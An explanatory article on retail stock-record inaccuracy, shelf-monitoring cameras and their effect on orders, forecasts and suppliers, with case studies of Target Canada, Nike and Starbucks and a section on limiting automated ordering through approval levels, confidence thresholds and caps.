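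A false zero can also keep goods off the shelf. The Grocer quotes a productivity director at Morrisons, who says the supermarket's camera system "won't send a colleague to a task that has zero stock record". This saves staff a pointless walk if the record is right, but if it is wrong, the tubs stay in the fridge and the shelf stays empty, at least until the unnecessary delivery arrives.

### What a picture shows about the stock

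Setting the stock record to zero corrects it for the shampoo but makes it wrong for the soup, and the two shelves look alike in pictures. Saldinger described a real pair like this, missing vitamins and missing paper plates, and in both cases a person had to go and look.

Datascan's *Generating Inventory Data Through Video Analytics* (2021) describes two early trials in which cameras could detect whether a product was on the shelf but could not count the units. The American pharmacy chain Walgreens used its existing ceiling cameras to look for missing products, while the French grocer Monoprix put cameras at the shelf edge and combined them with electronic price labels. Datascan doubts that a ceiling camera could ever see to the back of a low shelf. The company sells stock-counting software, so it has a reason to stress what cameras can't do, but its point about the viewing angle is hard to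 dispute.

Focal Systems says that with cameras covering the main shelves, secondary displays, top shelves and backrooms, it knows exactly what a store has and where. More cameras leave fewer places unseen, but stock could still be in a closed fridge, on a trolley or behind another product.

A picture can establish a minimum for the stock but not a maximum. If the camera correctly identifies six jars on the shelf and the record shows zero, the record is too low by at least six. An empty shelf doesn't prove that there are no jars elsewhere in the building. Software therefore has better grounds for raising a record than for lowering one to zero, but ending a freeze requires lowering it.

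### How accurate the records are before any camera arrives

Using cameras to correct stock records is worthwhile because most of the records are wrong. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one American retailer and found errors in 65%. The average error was five units, or 35% of the average number on the shelf. Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4% of the variation in the errors, and differences between stores for only 2.7%. A chain looking for its worst records should probably compare categories before stores.

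That retailer sold general merchandise, but Rekik and colleagues found almost the same share in British groceries, using about 150,000 count results for about 24,000 SKUs. The record was too high in 39.4% of cases and too low in 25.3%, so only about a third were exactly right. However, 90% of all records were within ten units of the true stock. Errors were larger for products with more stock, more frequent deliveries or a short life. They were slightly smaller for products that had been on promotion, perhaps because staff check promotional stock more closely.

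The ECR report is broader, covering 91 stores of seven European retailers. It uses the 233,000 SKUs, out of about a million, that fitted the experiment. Overall, 59.5% of the records were wrong, and the share was 63.4% at the grocery and general retailers. It ranged from 73% at one grocer to 6% at a fashion chain with expensive products, small backrooms and guards watching the security cameras.

These figures depend on what counts as an error. The ECR report treats a record as wrong if it is off by a single unit, though an error that size matters much less for 60 tins of beans than for a single bottle of champagne. Western Grocer's *Improving Inventory Record Accuracy Evidence and guidance to boost sales* (2026), a press release from ECR, lists eight ways of measuring record inaccuracy and warns that retailers often compare results that use different ones. Focal Systems claims to bring inventory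 data to better than 95% accuracy, which could mean that 95% of records match exactly or only that the total number of units is within 5%. Matching 95% of records exactly would be a very large improvement on ordinary stores, which match about 35% to 40%.

Records also go wrong again soon after a count. At one of the seven retailers, staff counted wine and spirits, toys and pet products, corrected the records, and then repeated the count 11 times over 14 weeks without making further corrections. After a week, only about 40% of the records were right, and by the end about 21% were. The early drop seems too fast for theft alone, and some of it may come from miscounts that added new errors during the correction. Still, a store that corrects its records twice a year is working with mostly wrong numbers nearly all the time, which is the best argument for correcting them continuously.

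### What happens to sales after a full count

The best-designed experiment on this question comes from the 2026 paper on British groceries. Rekik and colleagues took two of the British chain's small city-centre stores, both last counted about six months earlier, and tossed a coin to decide which would get a full count. They then compared sales of 5,657 SKUs in the two stores over the two months before the count and the two months after.

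The headline 11% rise in sales is relative to the other store. Average sales per SKU fell in both, from £4.21 to £3.53 in the uncounted store and from £3.96 to £3.67 in the counted one. The fall was about 40p smaller in the counted store, which is 11% of the uncounted store's £3.53.

All of the gain was on items whose stock record had been too high, and it came to about £1.05 per SKU for those items. Items whose record was correct or too low showed no significant change. This pattern is consistent with the count having ended many freezes. It also makes two other explanations less likely. If a local event or the crew's tidying before the count had raised sales, items with accurate records should have sold better too.

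Fresh food gained about 81p per SKU and other products about 20p, but fresh food already sold nearly four times as much, so the gain was between 11% and 12% of sales in both groups. This result therefore doesn't show that fresh food gains more for each pound of sales, though retailers have other reasons to count it first.

The experiment compared one pair of stores, and something else may have changed in one of them during those months. Self-service tills made up 68% of checkouts in the counted store and 36% in the other, and only the uncounted store let customers collect online orders. In the split by type of error, some of the £1.05 could reflect how well the affected items were selling before the count, because products that sell well tend to have larger errors and the equation doesn't control for earlier sales. The researchers say, however, that allowing for differences between individual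 SKUs left their estimates unchanged. They also point out that they had no data on the shelves themselves, so freezing is a likely explanation, but nobody observed it directly.

The ECR experiment was larger but made a weaker comparison. Each retailer matched stores that would get a count with similar stores that would not, and Rekik, Syntetos and Glock compared sales in the two groups afterwards, usually over 12 weeks. The counted stores sold 3.8% to 8.4% more, 6.0% on average. Because the calculation uses only sales after the count, any advantage the counted stores already had would look like a benefit of counting. But the matching took earlier sales into account, and items with accurate records sold almost equally in both groups, which suggests any such advantage was small.

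The two experiments had different results for records that are too low. In the ECR data, sales were 7.9% higher than in the comparison stores after these records were corrected, and 9.9% higher after corrections to records that were too high. Retailers told the researchers that this might happen because an employee who finds a gap looks the item up on a handheld device, sees a false zero, and orders more without searching the backroom. The shelf stays empty in the meantime. One possible reason the British experiment didn't find this effect is that its two stores were small convenience shops, which may have fewer places for stock to get lost.

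Both experiments have ties to the stock-counting business. RGIS, a firm that counts stock for retailers, helped fund the ECR report, and the 2026 paper's acknowledgements list a late RGIS employee as a member of the team. The two also share three authors and ECR's support, so they aren't entirely separate confirmations. DeHoratius and Raman's much lower estimate, that freezing costs about 1% of sales, came from a simulation that ignored every other effect of a bad record. The true benefit for a typical store could reasonably be between 1% and 11%.

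Correcting a stock record doesn't always increase sales. The ECR report describes products whose sales fell after a correction, mostly ones that thieves target. When the corrected record triggers a new delivery of these products, there is more to steal. If a camera restarts ordering and nobody checks why the shelf was empty, this could happen again with every order.

### Cameras that correct the record

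These experiments tested full counts, in which people counted the units of every product, including those in the backroom, so they don't justify promising an 11% rise, or even 4%, from installing cameras. A camera that detects empty shelves can help with only some of the errors that a count corrects. If the record shows 30 tins but there are 22, for example, the shelf looks well stocked and the camera detects no problem.

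Cameras should be most useful for detecting long freezes. At the retailer with the repeated counts, 2,402 SKUs (8.8% of those in the experiment) were out of stock throughout. Some may have been products the retailer no longer wanted to sell, but hourly images would have revealed the rest on the first day. Freezes are also among the few errors that cannot correct themselves. *Fixing Phantom Stockouts* notes that this kind of shortage continues until a person inspects the shelf, and the study uses a run of days without sales to decide when to inspect.

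False zeros are the main danger, and the ECR report has some relevant evidence that predates cameras. At the same retailer, products for which staff had manually removed more units from the record tended to have more unrecorded stock at the next count. Adding units was associated with the opposite error. This doesn't prove that the corrections caused the errors, because products that are hard to keep track of probably get more corrections of every kind. But the report suggests that a correction could cause an error when an employee checking for gaps can't find a misplaced product and removes it from the record, and someone later finds it. One retailer in the study worried that checking for gaps too often made its records worse.

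Rekik and colleagues cite a 1960 study in which Rinehart found that correction procedures had themselves caused around 80% of the discrepancies he examined. The study long predates modern stock systems, so the percentage is mainly of historical interest. But corrections can still introduce errors, and a camera system can check for gaps every hour and repeat the same mistake in hundreds of stores. Suppose the software sets 200 stock records to zero in a store each day, and one in ten of those products is in the backroom. That creates 20 false zeros a day, and there could be several hundred after a month if nobody corrects them.

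It is safer for the image to create a task first. The employee looks in the backroom and at any second display, fills the shelf if the product is there, and reports a zero if it isn't. This takes a few minutes, but the stock record changes only after someone has searched. The check is most worthwhile for fresh food, where a false zero leads straight to waste. For other products, a retailer can use a model like the one Cardiff University (2026) describes to choose which records to check. That model predicts the most likely errors from data that stores already collect.

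### Measured effects of shelf monitoring

There is little evidence on what happens when cameras help correct stock records, and the most relevant figures come from a vendor. Simbe's *Leading North American Grocer Links Better On-Shelf Availability to $640K* describes a trial of the Tally robot in four supermarkets and four discount stores of an unnamed chain. The retailer paired each store with a similar one without a robot and compared their year-on-year changes in sales. Over three months, the discount stores did 6.2% better than their partners and the supermarkets 0.9% better. Phantom inventory fell by 45% within two months.

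The matched stores make this more informative than most vendors' accounts, but about 93% of the extra $640,000 a month came from the four discount stores, and Simbe gives no margin of error. With four stores in each group, the 0.9% could easily be due to chance. Simbe also reports that the share of products available on the shelf improved by 22% in the supermarkets and 30% in the discount stores. A store that already has 90% of its products on the shelf can't raise that figure by 22%, so the percentages may refer to a fall in the number of gaps, which would be a smaller but still worthwhile improvement.

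In this trial, managers printed lists of problems and sent employees to deal with them. The robots didn't order anything. Staff restocked 11% more items than before and resolved 67% of problems within 48 hours, up from 60%. Some of the extra sales must have come from filling shelves with goods that were already in the backroom, which requires no change to the stock record. The trial suggests that images and employees together can increase sales and reduce phantom inventory, but it can't show what software would achieve by correcting the records alone.

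Morrisons, with cameras in about 500 stores, would be a much larger test. Its logistics director told The Grocer that staff can now correct phantom inventory as soon as it appears, that stores need less stock to keep their shelves full, and that they throw away less food. He gave no figures, and the article ends by directing readers to Focal's website.

The conference paper *Human Computer Interaction, Artificial Intelligence and Intelligent Augmentation* describes a field experiment with the food company Danone in which AI shelf monitoring significantly raised product sales. Part of the gain disappeared when the monitoring ended, so a short trial with cameras may not have a lasting effect. The gain came from independent shops, where agreements about shelf space vary more than in chains, so it probably had more to do with Danone getting the space it had paid for than with stock records.

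Radio tags have had a more rigorous test. *RFID-Enabled Visibility and Retail Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (Hardgrave, Aloysius and Goyal, 2013) reports two experiments. In the first, one product category was counted by hand every day for 23 weeks in 13 stores, eight with tags on the cartons and five without. The second covered five categories in 62 stores, half of them with tags. The tags made the stock records more accurate in both experiments. This result doesn't carry over to cameras, because a tag can register a carton's move from the backroom to the shop floor and a shelf image can't. But a camera trial could use the same method, and regular counts by hand would show how many of the software's zeros were false.

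Such a trial would also need to measure waste. Simbe's account has no waste figure, Morrisons has published only a general claim, and the ECR researchers deliberately left out the cost of holding extra stock. A retailer could see its sales rise and not notice that it was throwing away some of its fresh food unsold.

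## How one error spreads to suppliers, forecasts and other stores

In the soup example, a false zero made one store throw away 24 tubs. The harm can spread much further, because forecasting software uses the store's sales figures, suppliers plan production around its orders, and the chain's other stores usually run the same model.

### Forecasts made from empty shelves

Ordering programs often calculate the target level from a forecast of daily sales. One common method, exponential smoothing, takes a weighted average of the latest sales and the previous forecast:

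new forecast = 0.3 × latest sales + 0.7 × previous forecast

Suppose customers want 10 packs of pasta a day and the forecast is 10. One day the shelf is empty for half the opening hours because nobody has brought more out of the backroom, so only five packs sell. The new forecast is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.5, although customers still want 10. The 0.3 is the smoothing weight, and a higher weight makes the forecast react faster to new sales.

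The order changes by much more than the forecast. Suppose the software orders every evening and its target is six days of forecast sales. The target drops from 60 to 51, and the available stock is 55, so the software orders nothing:

| Day | Customers want | Recorded sales | New forecast | New target | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gap | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Shelf empty for half the day | 10 | 5 | 8.5 | 51 | 0 |
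| One day later | 10 | 10 | 9.0 | 54 | 9 |
| Two days later | 10 | 10 | 9.3 | 56 | 12 |
| Three days later | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 57 | 11 |

After a week of normal sales the forecast is back to 9.9, so a single bad day does little lasting damage, but a long gap does more. If phantom inventory stops the item from being reordered, each day without a sale cuts the forecast by 30%, and after a week it is about 0.8 packs a day. When someone corrects the record, the software sets a target stock of about five packs, which is half a day's normal sales.

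Forecasts can also shrink when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a shop sells sandwiches that last one day, and customers want six on quiet days and 14 on busy ones, an average of 10. If the shop stocks 10, it sells six or 10, an average of eight. If it then stocks eight, average sales fall to seven, and the forecast keeps drifting towards six. The shop could measure the true average by stocking 14, but it would throw away eight sandwiches on every quiet day.

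When a product runs out, the sales figure shows only that customers wanted at least that many, a problem statisticians call censored demand. The simplest correction is to leave those days out of the data used for the forecast, but products tend to run out on the busiest days, so the remaining days understate demand. Another correction is to scale the sales up to a full day. Five packs sold in half a day become 10, or about 8.3 if those hours normally bring in 60% of the day's sales.

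If nobody knows when the product ran out, software can estimate average demand by finding the value that makes the whole sales history most likely. For a day when stock remained, it uses the probability that customers wanted exactly the number sold, and for a sell-out day, the probability that they wanted at least that many. The estimate depends on the assumed pattern of demand, and the data contain little information about demand above the most the store has ever stocked.

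All these corrections require knowing which days had a shortage, and the stock record is a poor guide. In the pasta example, it showed at least 50 packs all day. A shelf camera can record when the shelf was empty, which may be one of its more useful contributions to ordering, but its errors then affect the forecast too. If five packs sold because trade was slow, and the camera wrongly reported an empty shelf for half the day, scaling up would double the sales figure to 10. Substitution causes another error, because some customers who can't find their usual pasta buy the one beside it. Raising the first pasta's forecast without lowering the second's counts those customers twice.

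A retailer can also stock more than the forecast for a while and see what sells. Starbucks tried something like this in 2024, testing larger shipments of selected products for about eight weeks and ending the test after a change of chief executive. Its ordering program used machine learning to predict each store's sales, and employees said it tended to recommend too little, according to *Inside Starbucks' supply struggles*, a Reuters investigation by Cunningham published in January 2026. Censored demand could explain the low recommendations, but the article doesn't give their cause.

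### Orders that vary more than sales

The pasta supplier received orders for 10, 0, 9, 12 and 11 packs while customers wanted 10 every day. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) calls this the bullwhip effect, in which orders can vary more than sales and the variation tends to grow at each step away from the customer.

A companion article by Lee and his co-authors (1997) illustrates this effect with the beer game, in which players act as the customers, retailers, wholesalers and suppliers of a beer brand. The players can't talk to each other, and each decides how much to order using only the orders from the next player down the chain. Orders always swing more widely further up the chain.

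Lee and colleagues analyse four causes. The pasta example shows what they call demand signal processing, in which a store treats a change in recent sales as a sign of future demand and adjusts its target as well as replacing what it sold. The second cause is order batching. The shampoo shop sells four bottles a day, but its supplier receives an order for 16 every fourth day. Price changes also bunch orders together, because stores stock up during a discount and order little afterwards. The fourth cause is rationing. If a supplier can fill only part of each order, stores ask for more than they need, then cut back when supplies recover.

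A camera error can cause one of these effects, which can then lead to another. For example, if cameras wrongly record zero stock for many items, the resulting orders could use up a supplier's stock, and stores that received short deliveries might then inflate their next orders.

*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) calculates the minimum effect of forecasting. In its model, a store forecasts with a moving average, which is the average of the last *p* days' sales, and deliveries take *L* days. Each day the store orders enough to replace what it sold, plus or minus any change in its target stock level.

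The target is *L* times the average. When a new day enters the average, the oldest day drops out, so the target changes by *L/p* times the difference between them. This gives:

order = (1 + L/p) × newest day's sales − (L/p) × sales on the day that dropped out

If sales on different days are independent, the variance of the order (a measure of how widely it swings) is the variance of demand multiplied by the sum of the two squared coefficients. Written out, that gives the bound:

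order variance ÷ demand variance ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With a two-day lead time and a four-day average, the result is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. It is a minimum because stores also hold safety stock, and recalculating that from recent sales adds more variation. The ratio depends heavily on both numbers:

| Lead time | 4-day average | 7-day average | 28-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
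| 7 days | 10.6 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

Averaging demand over a longer period gives steadier orders, but the software takes longer to notice a real change in demand. A shorter lead time also steadies orders, without that delay, but more frequent deliveries cost money.

The order equation also shows how one bad reading affects later orders. With the two-day lead time and four-day average, if five packs sell one day instead of 10, the next order falls from 10 to 2.5. Four days later, when the bad day drops out of the average, the order jumps to 12.5, so the supplier faces a second disruption well after somebody refilled the shelf.

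The bound assumes one store and one manufacturer, a fixed lead time, and demand that varies independently around a stable average. It also assumes that customers wait for a missing product and that the store can return surplus stock for free. In real stores, customers leave or buy something else, sales follow a weekly pattern, and returns are rarely free. The bound is therefore better for comparing ordering rules than for predicting a particular supplier's orders.

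If a wholesaler applies the same rule to the orders it receives, the minimum ratio rises to 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. Chen and colleagues found that giving every company in the chain the customer sales data reduces the effect without removing it. In this example the ratio falls to 5. Sharing sales data doesn't solve the censoring problem, because every company would still see sales of five packs.

### One model in every store

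Employees also miscount stock, but their mistakes differ from store to store. Suppose staff in 400 stores count the same product, and the errors in each store have a standard deviation of four units. If the errors are independent and average zero, most of them cancel, and the chain's total is typically off by about 80 units. If the same model overcounts by four units in every store, the total is off by 1,600.

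Most real cases fall in between. For *n* stores whose errors have standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ between any two stores:

typical error in the total = σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

A correlation of only 0.1 between stores' errors raises the typical error from 80 units to about 510. A chain can therefore have a serious problem even if its stores share only a small part of their errors.

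Human mistakes don't cancel completely either. In the British supermarkets that Rekik and colleagues studied, stock records were too high more often than too low. Staff in every store may also misread the same confusing label. Even when errors cancel, only the warehouse and the supplier benefit, because each store still has its own surplus or shortage.

New packaging can easily cause the same error in many stores. Suppose a dairy changes the lid on a yoghurt and the model no longer recognises it. As the old pots sell out over a few days, 500 stores report a gap where the new pots are. If the software sets each store's stock record to zero and orders 24 pots, the dairy receives orders for 12,000 pots that nobody needs. The dairy may reasonably mistake this for a surge in demand and schedule extra production, just as the stores fill up and stop ordering.

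A bad software update can affect every product at once. If an update doubled the 380 false alarms per scan in the earlier example, 500 such stores would together have 190,000 extra false alarms each time they all ran a scan. Releasing updates to a few stores first would limit the damage, but it wouldn't help with the yoghurt, because the new lid reaches every store regardless of which version of the model the store runs.

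Head office can check for an error shared across stores by comparing the model's readings with checkout data. Comparing stores with each other won't reveal the error, because their readings all agree. If hundreds of stores report that a yoghurt is missing but most are still selling it at the usual rate, the model is probably wrong. This check works within hours for a popular product, but could take many days for one that sells twice a week.

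### Target Canada and Nike

Two of the best-known failures of automated ordering came from bad data and badly connected software. Both show how far an error can spread once it affects orders, although neither involved a vision model.

The American retailer Target opened its first Canadian stores in March 2013 and filed for bankruptcy protection there in January 2015. *The Last Days of Target*, Joe Castaldo's account in Canadian Business, draws on interviews with close to 30 former employees. They described young, hurried staff entering details of about 75,000 products into a new system that had no automatic error check. Some dimensions were in inches instead of centimetres, and some prices were in the wrong currency. An internal team estimated that the information was accurate about 30% of the time, compared with 98% to 99% in the United States.

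Target Canada's stores all depended on the same product data, so one wrong entry could cause trouble across the country. If an employee recorded 1,000 toothbrushes as 10 boxes of 100 and they arrived as four boxes of 250, the warehouse software couldn't process the shipment, and workers set it aside. The program that told employees when to refill shelves needed the exact dimensions of every product and shelf. The company's president switched that program off when the first three stores opened, and staff had to check the shelves on foot.

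The forecasts were wrong too. The forecasting software needed years of sales history, which a new chain didn't have, so buyers relied on head office projections that treated the new stores like established American ones. Warehouses overflowed while store shelves were empty. Some analysts then switched off automatic replenishment for out-of-stock products to improve their own performance figures, since the system would no longer report those products as missing. Managers discovered this in 2014, restored the function and built a tool to record when anyone turned it off.

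Target (2015) reported a pre-tax loss of $5.1 billion on leaving Canada. Fortune (2015) gives earlier operating losses of $122 million in 2011, $369 million in 2012 and $941 million in 2013. These figures cover the whole venture, including expensive leases and stores in poor locations, and nobody has separated out the cost of the data errors.

Target opened three stores first, and they exposed the problems, but it opened 21 more the same month, before it had fixed the causes. This weakens the argument, made by a consultant quoted by Canada's Trade Commissioner Service, that one or two test stores might have exposed the problems in time.

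Nike's failure began in June 2000 with planning software from i2. According to CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, which draws on court documents, the program that predicted demand and the one that planned production used different business rules and data formats. The system ignored some factory orders, duplicated others, and deleted order data after six to eight weeks, so planners couldn't check what they had asked each factory to make. Factories received far too many orders for one basketball shoe, the Air Garnett, and too few for Air Jordans. Nike made five million pairs of spring shoes that it had no orders for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With Big Software Projects, Firms Find Haste Makes Waste*.

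In February 2001, Nike cut its forecast for quarterly earnings from 50–55 cents a share to 34–38 cents, partly because of the new system (*Form 8-K*, 2001). Nike's *Form 10-Q* (2001) reported a quarterly profit of $97.4 million, down 33% from a year earlier. The filing also attributes the fall to weak American demand for footwear and a weak euro, so the software accounts for only part of it.

Nike said it had fixed the software by November 2000, but in the filing it expected the disruption to affect revenue until about November 2001, while it sold off the surplus. Nike's manufacturing cycle took nine months, so many of the wrong shoes were presumably already on their way by the time of the fix. In 2001 Nike moved most of its sneaker planning to a system based more on actual orders than on predictions. CIO reports that people also began to check whether the computer's forecasts made sense,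 and relied more on their own judgement for new or unpredictable products.

### Starbucks and its counting app

The clearest recent case that did involve a vision model is at Starbucks. In September 2025 the company introduced an app from a small firm, NomadGo, to count milk, syrups and other drink supplies. Employees pointed a tablet at the shelves, and the app identified and counted the products from camera and lidar data. GeekWire, summarising a Fast Company investigation, reports that the app went to all 11,300 company-operated stores in North America and was meant to cut counting from an hour to 10 or 12 minutes.

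The app was 99% accurate in controlled tests. In the stores, reflections in shiny refrigerators could double the milk count, and ten workers and managers told Reuters that the app often confused similar products or missed them. In a Starbucks promotional video, the app failed to recognise a bottle of peppermint syrup.

NomadGo's chief executive said that retraining the model for holiday cups or limited-edition packaging could take up to six weeks, and the developers sometimes learned of a new design only after it had reached stores. Thousands of stores could therefore have had trouble counting the same item for much of the time it was on sale.

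The evidence that miscounts led to wrong deliveries is thin. Rogelberg (2026), in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*, cites Carl Addison, a shift supervisor in Washington state, who said that when the app overcounted a product, the store didn't receive enough of it. An ordinary reorder rule would have the same result. Rogelberg also writes that undercounts led to shortages, which is the opposite of what one would expect and may be a slip. Addison added that the app became less accurate over time, which would fit drift, but he was describing his own experience, not a measurement.

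Starbucks also had supply problems that the counting app didn't cause. In early 2024, long before the rollout, less than a third of deliveries to its distribution centres arrived on time and in full, according to two former employees. Stores had too many sandwiches and pastries in September 2025 after the company scaled back its separate ordering program, and the app didn't cover food.

Starbucks said the app had improved product availability but gave no figure. It retired the app in May 2026 and went back to counting by hand. Cunningham quotes the company's explanation that it wanted to standardise counting across its stores. Neither Starbucks nor NomadGo has published the cost of the miscounts or the number of wrong deliveries they caused.

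## Limiting what the system may do on its own

No camera or model is accurate enough to prevent every false zero, so a retailer also has to decide which actions the software may take without a person's approval. The software's authority can be set at one of four levels:

| Level | What the software may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Record or display a reading | Show an empty shelf on a manager's screen |
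| Propose | Prepare an action that a person must approve | Draft an order for 24 tubs of fresh soup |
| Act within limits | Start an action itself, up to a set size or number | Order tinned soup, but no more than two weeks' sales |
| Act freely | Start any action of that kind | Add empty shelves to a worklist |

Each action needs its own level of autonomy. A camera system can send employees to shelves without approval but only propose changes to the stock record. If a chain sets one level for every action, either people will have to approve every trip to the backroom or the software will buy fresh food unchecked.

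The right level depends on what a mistake costs, whether anyone can undo it, and how much time there is to cancel:

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Can someone undo it? | Time to cancel | Reasonable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send someone to a shelf | A few minutes | Nothing to undo | Until the person sets off | Act freely |
| Set a stock record to zero | Repeated wrong orders | Yes, if anyone notices | Until the next ordering run | Propose |
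| Order tinned food | Surplus that sells later | Partly | Until the supplier's deadline | Act within limits |
| Order fresh food | Waste | Not after delivery | Until the supplier's deadline | Propose, or act within tight limits |

How easily an order can be reversed can depend on the time of day. If a supplier accepts cancellations until 2 p.m., an order placed at 9 a.m. is easy to reverse, but one placed at 1:55 p.m. is practically final. Machines that move near people need separate safeguards.

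### How sure the software should be before it acts

A retailer can calculate how likely a detection must be to be right before acting on it makes sense. Call this probability *p*. A false action costs *F*, and a missed one costs *M*. If the software acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because it pays *F* only when the detection is wrong. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × M. Acting is at least as good when:

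(1 − p) × F ≤ p × M

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p ≥ F ÷ (F + M)

If a wasted trip to the shelf costs £1 in staff time and leaving a real gap unfilled loses £6 in profit, the threshold for sending someone is a 14% chance (1 ÷ 7) that the gap is real. At that threshold, six trips in seven are wasted, and their total cost of £6 equals the profit saved by the seventh.

If an unneeded order of fresh soup wastes £40 of food, and failing to order when the soup has run out loses £10 in profit, the threshold is 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. For tinned soup, an unneeded order might cost only £2 in storage, which would lower the threshold to 17%.

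In the earlier example of a system with 99.3% recall, 72% of the alarms were correct on an ordinary day and 33% after a thorough restock. Both figures are well above the threshold for sending someone to look but below the threshold for ordering fresh soup.

*M* is the cost of failing to act now, which may be much less than the cost of never acting. If the next image will resolve the uncertainty in an hour, and an hour's delay loses only £1 in profit, ordering immediately makes sense only above 40 ÷ 41, or 98%. The threshold drops back to 80% just before the supplier's deadline, when waiting would cost a whole day's sales. If a person can check cheaply, the threshold for acting without that check rises in the same way.

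The costs are estimates, and the threshold changes with them. If the wasted soup costs £20 instead of £40, the threshold is 67%. *F* should also include costs to other people, such as the time a supplier spends cancelling an order.

### Calibrated confidence

The formula needs a probability, but a detection model's score may not be one. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the alarms it scores at 90% are correct. Neural networks are often overconfident, and even a model that finds most gaps can give scores that are too high.

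Employees check calibration by comparing the model's scores with what they find on a sample of shelves. Suppose they check 100 alarms that the model scored at about 90%, and 75 are correct. A program that compared the raw score with the 80% threshold would let all of these alarms trigger soup orders, even though their 75% accuracy is below the threshold.

One common correction, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant, which engineers choose to fit a set of checked images. If the constant is 2, this takes the square root of the odds, so a score of 90%, or nine to one, becomes three to one, or 75%. An alarm then needs a raw score of about 94% to reach a corrected 80%. The correction doesn't change which alarms rank highest, so it can't separate real gaps from shadows if the model gives both the same score.

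A hundred checks is also a small sample. With 75 correct out of 100, the true share could plausibly be between about 66% and 83%, a range that includes the threshold. Four times as many checks would roughly halve the width of that range.

A well-calibrated model may correctly estimate the probability that a shelf is empty, but an order should depend on the probability that the store needs more stock. If the model is 99% sure that the soup shelf is empty, but a quarter of such gaps have stock in the backroom, the probability that a soup order is right is only about 74%. Employees therefore have to search the backroom when they collect calibration data, or the resulting probabilities will overstate how likely it is that an order is needed.

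Calibration also depends on the base rate of empty shelves. Scores calibrated on afternoon images, when many shelves are empty, will be too high after an overnight restock. A store could fit separate corrections for different times of day, but each would need its own sample of checked images.

### Conformal prediction

Another method, conformal prediction, gives a list of possible answers instead of a single probability. It suits the problem of choosing among similar-looking SKUs. To build lists that contain the right product at least 90% of the time:

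1. Collect 99 images that the model did not train on, and have people identify the product in each.
2. Record the score that the model gave to the correct product in each image.
3. Sort these scores from highest to lowest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 15%.
4. For each new image, list every product that scores at least 15%.

If the model gives 55% to a small jar of peanut butter, 30% to the large jar and less than 15% to any other product, the list contains both jars, and the software should ask someone which jar it is. If only one product is on the list, the software can go on to the next check. A poor model still meets the 90% target, but its lists are longer, so the software has to ask more often.

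The guarantee is an average over all images and does not apply separately to the lists with one product. Suppose the software makes 1,000 lists, 600 of them with a single product, and 100 of the 1,000 omit the right product. If all 100 are single-product lists, one in six of the apparently certain answers is wrong. A retailer that wants to base orders on single-product lists has to measure their accuracy directly.

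Both methods assume that new images resemble the ones people checked. When the dairy in the earlier example changes its yoghurt lid, the model may give a high score to the wrong answer, and neither the corrected probability nor the list will show that anything has changed. Some versions of conformal prediction lengthen the lists after mistakes, but someone has to find the mistakes first. A safer design has people check a new sample of shelves every week or two, and moves an action from "act within limits" back to "propose" if the share of correct alarms falls below the threshold for that action.

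### Automatic checks before an order goes out

A confidence score can be wrong without warning, so the software should also check each order in ways that do not depend on the score. The checks below start with the earliest evidence and end with the last chance to cancel the order.

The system can be required to detect a gap in a second image before it acts. In the 20,000-position example, one scan produced 380 false alarms, or 2% of the stocked positions. If the errors in two scans were independent, only about eight stocked positions would cause a false alarm both times, while 986 of the 1,000 real gaps would be detected both times. Precision would rise from 72% to 99%.

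Real errors are not independent, because the new lid or parked trolley that caused one may still be there an hour later. If half of the false alarms had a lasting cause, at least 190 would remain and precision would be 84% at best. A picture from another angle would probably help more than a second one from the same camera. Waiting an hour for a fixed camera's next picture is usually acceptable, but a robot that makes three rounds a day may not return for eight hours.

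**Agreement with sales.** If customers buy a product independently and at a steady average rate, the number sold follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of selling none is:

probability of no sale = e^(−daily sales × days)

A product that normally sells four units a day has a 0.03% probability (e^(−8)) of going two days without a sale while it is on the shelf, so two days without a sale are strong evidence that customers can't find it. For a product that sells one unit every five days, the probability is 67% (e^(−0.4)), so this check is of little use for slow sellers.

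If the image alone gives a 50% chance that the shelf is empty, two days without a sale raise that probability to above 99.9% for the fast seller but only 60% for the slow one. The slow seller would need about seven days without a sale to reach 80%. This is a problem because slow sellers are also the items most likely to freeze.

A lack of sales can confirm a gap on the shelf, but it can't show that the store needs to order more, since soup in the backroom doesn't sell either. Sales are more useful for stopping a bad order, because continued sales suggest that the camera is wrong, as with the yoghurt.

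A system can also estimate the stock itself from sales and deliveries. *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Model for Inventory Level Estimation in Retail Marketing* (Reyes-Castro and Abad, 2016) treats the true stock as a hidden number that falls with each sale and sometimes by one more unit because of theft or damage. The program starts with guesses for the average sales and the loss rate, finds the most likely stock history under those guesses, uses that history to improve the guesses, and repeats until they stop changing. It then calculates the probability of every possible stock level, including zero. The threshold formula uses this kind of probability.

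The simulated stores used to test the method sold about five units a day and had a 25% chance each day of losing one. Over 60 days a store would lose about 15 units, more than the reorder point of 10, so ordering usually stopped. In a typical run the program estimated sales of 5.2 units a day and a loss rate of 32%. This was an easy test because the simulation followed the same assumptions as the program. In a real store, a thief who takes a whole carton would break the assumption that units are lost one at a time.

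**Caps on quantity and value.** A cap on quantity works better when it is set in days of sales rather than units. An order for 24 units is six days' supply of the soup, but four months' supply of a product that sells one every five days. A separate cap on value protects against expensive mistakes with products that have little sales history. Caps also block some good orders, for example before a heatwave, so someone needs to be able to raise them quickly.

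**A limit on changes per hour** guards against small mistakes that each pass every cap but still add up. If a store normally corrects about a dozen stock records an hour, a limit of 25 allows for a busy hour and stops a faulty update that tries to change hundreds. Once the software reaches the limit, it should only propose further changes until someone has checked. If it waited for the next hour and resumed, it would make the same bad changes more slowly.

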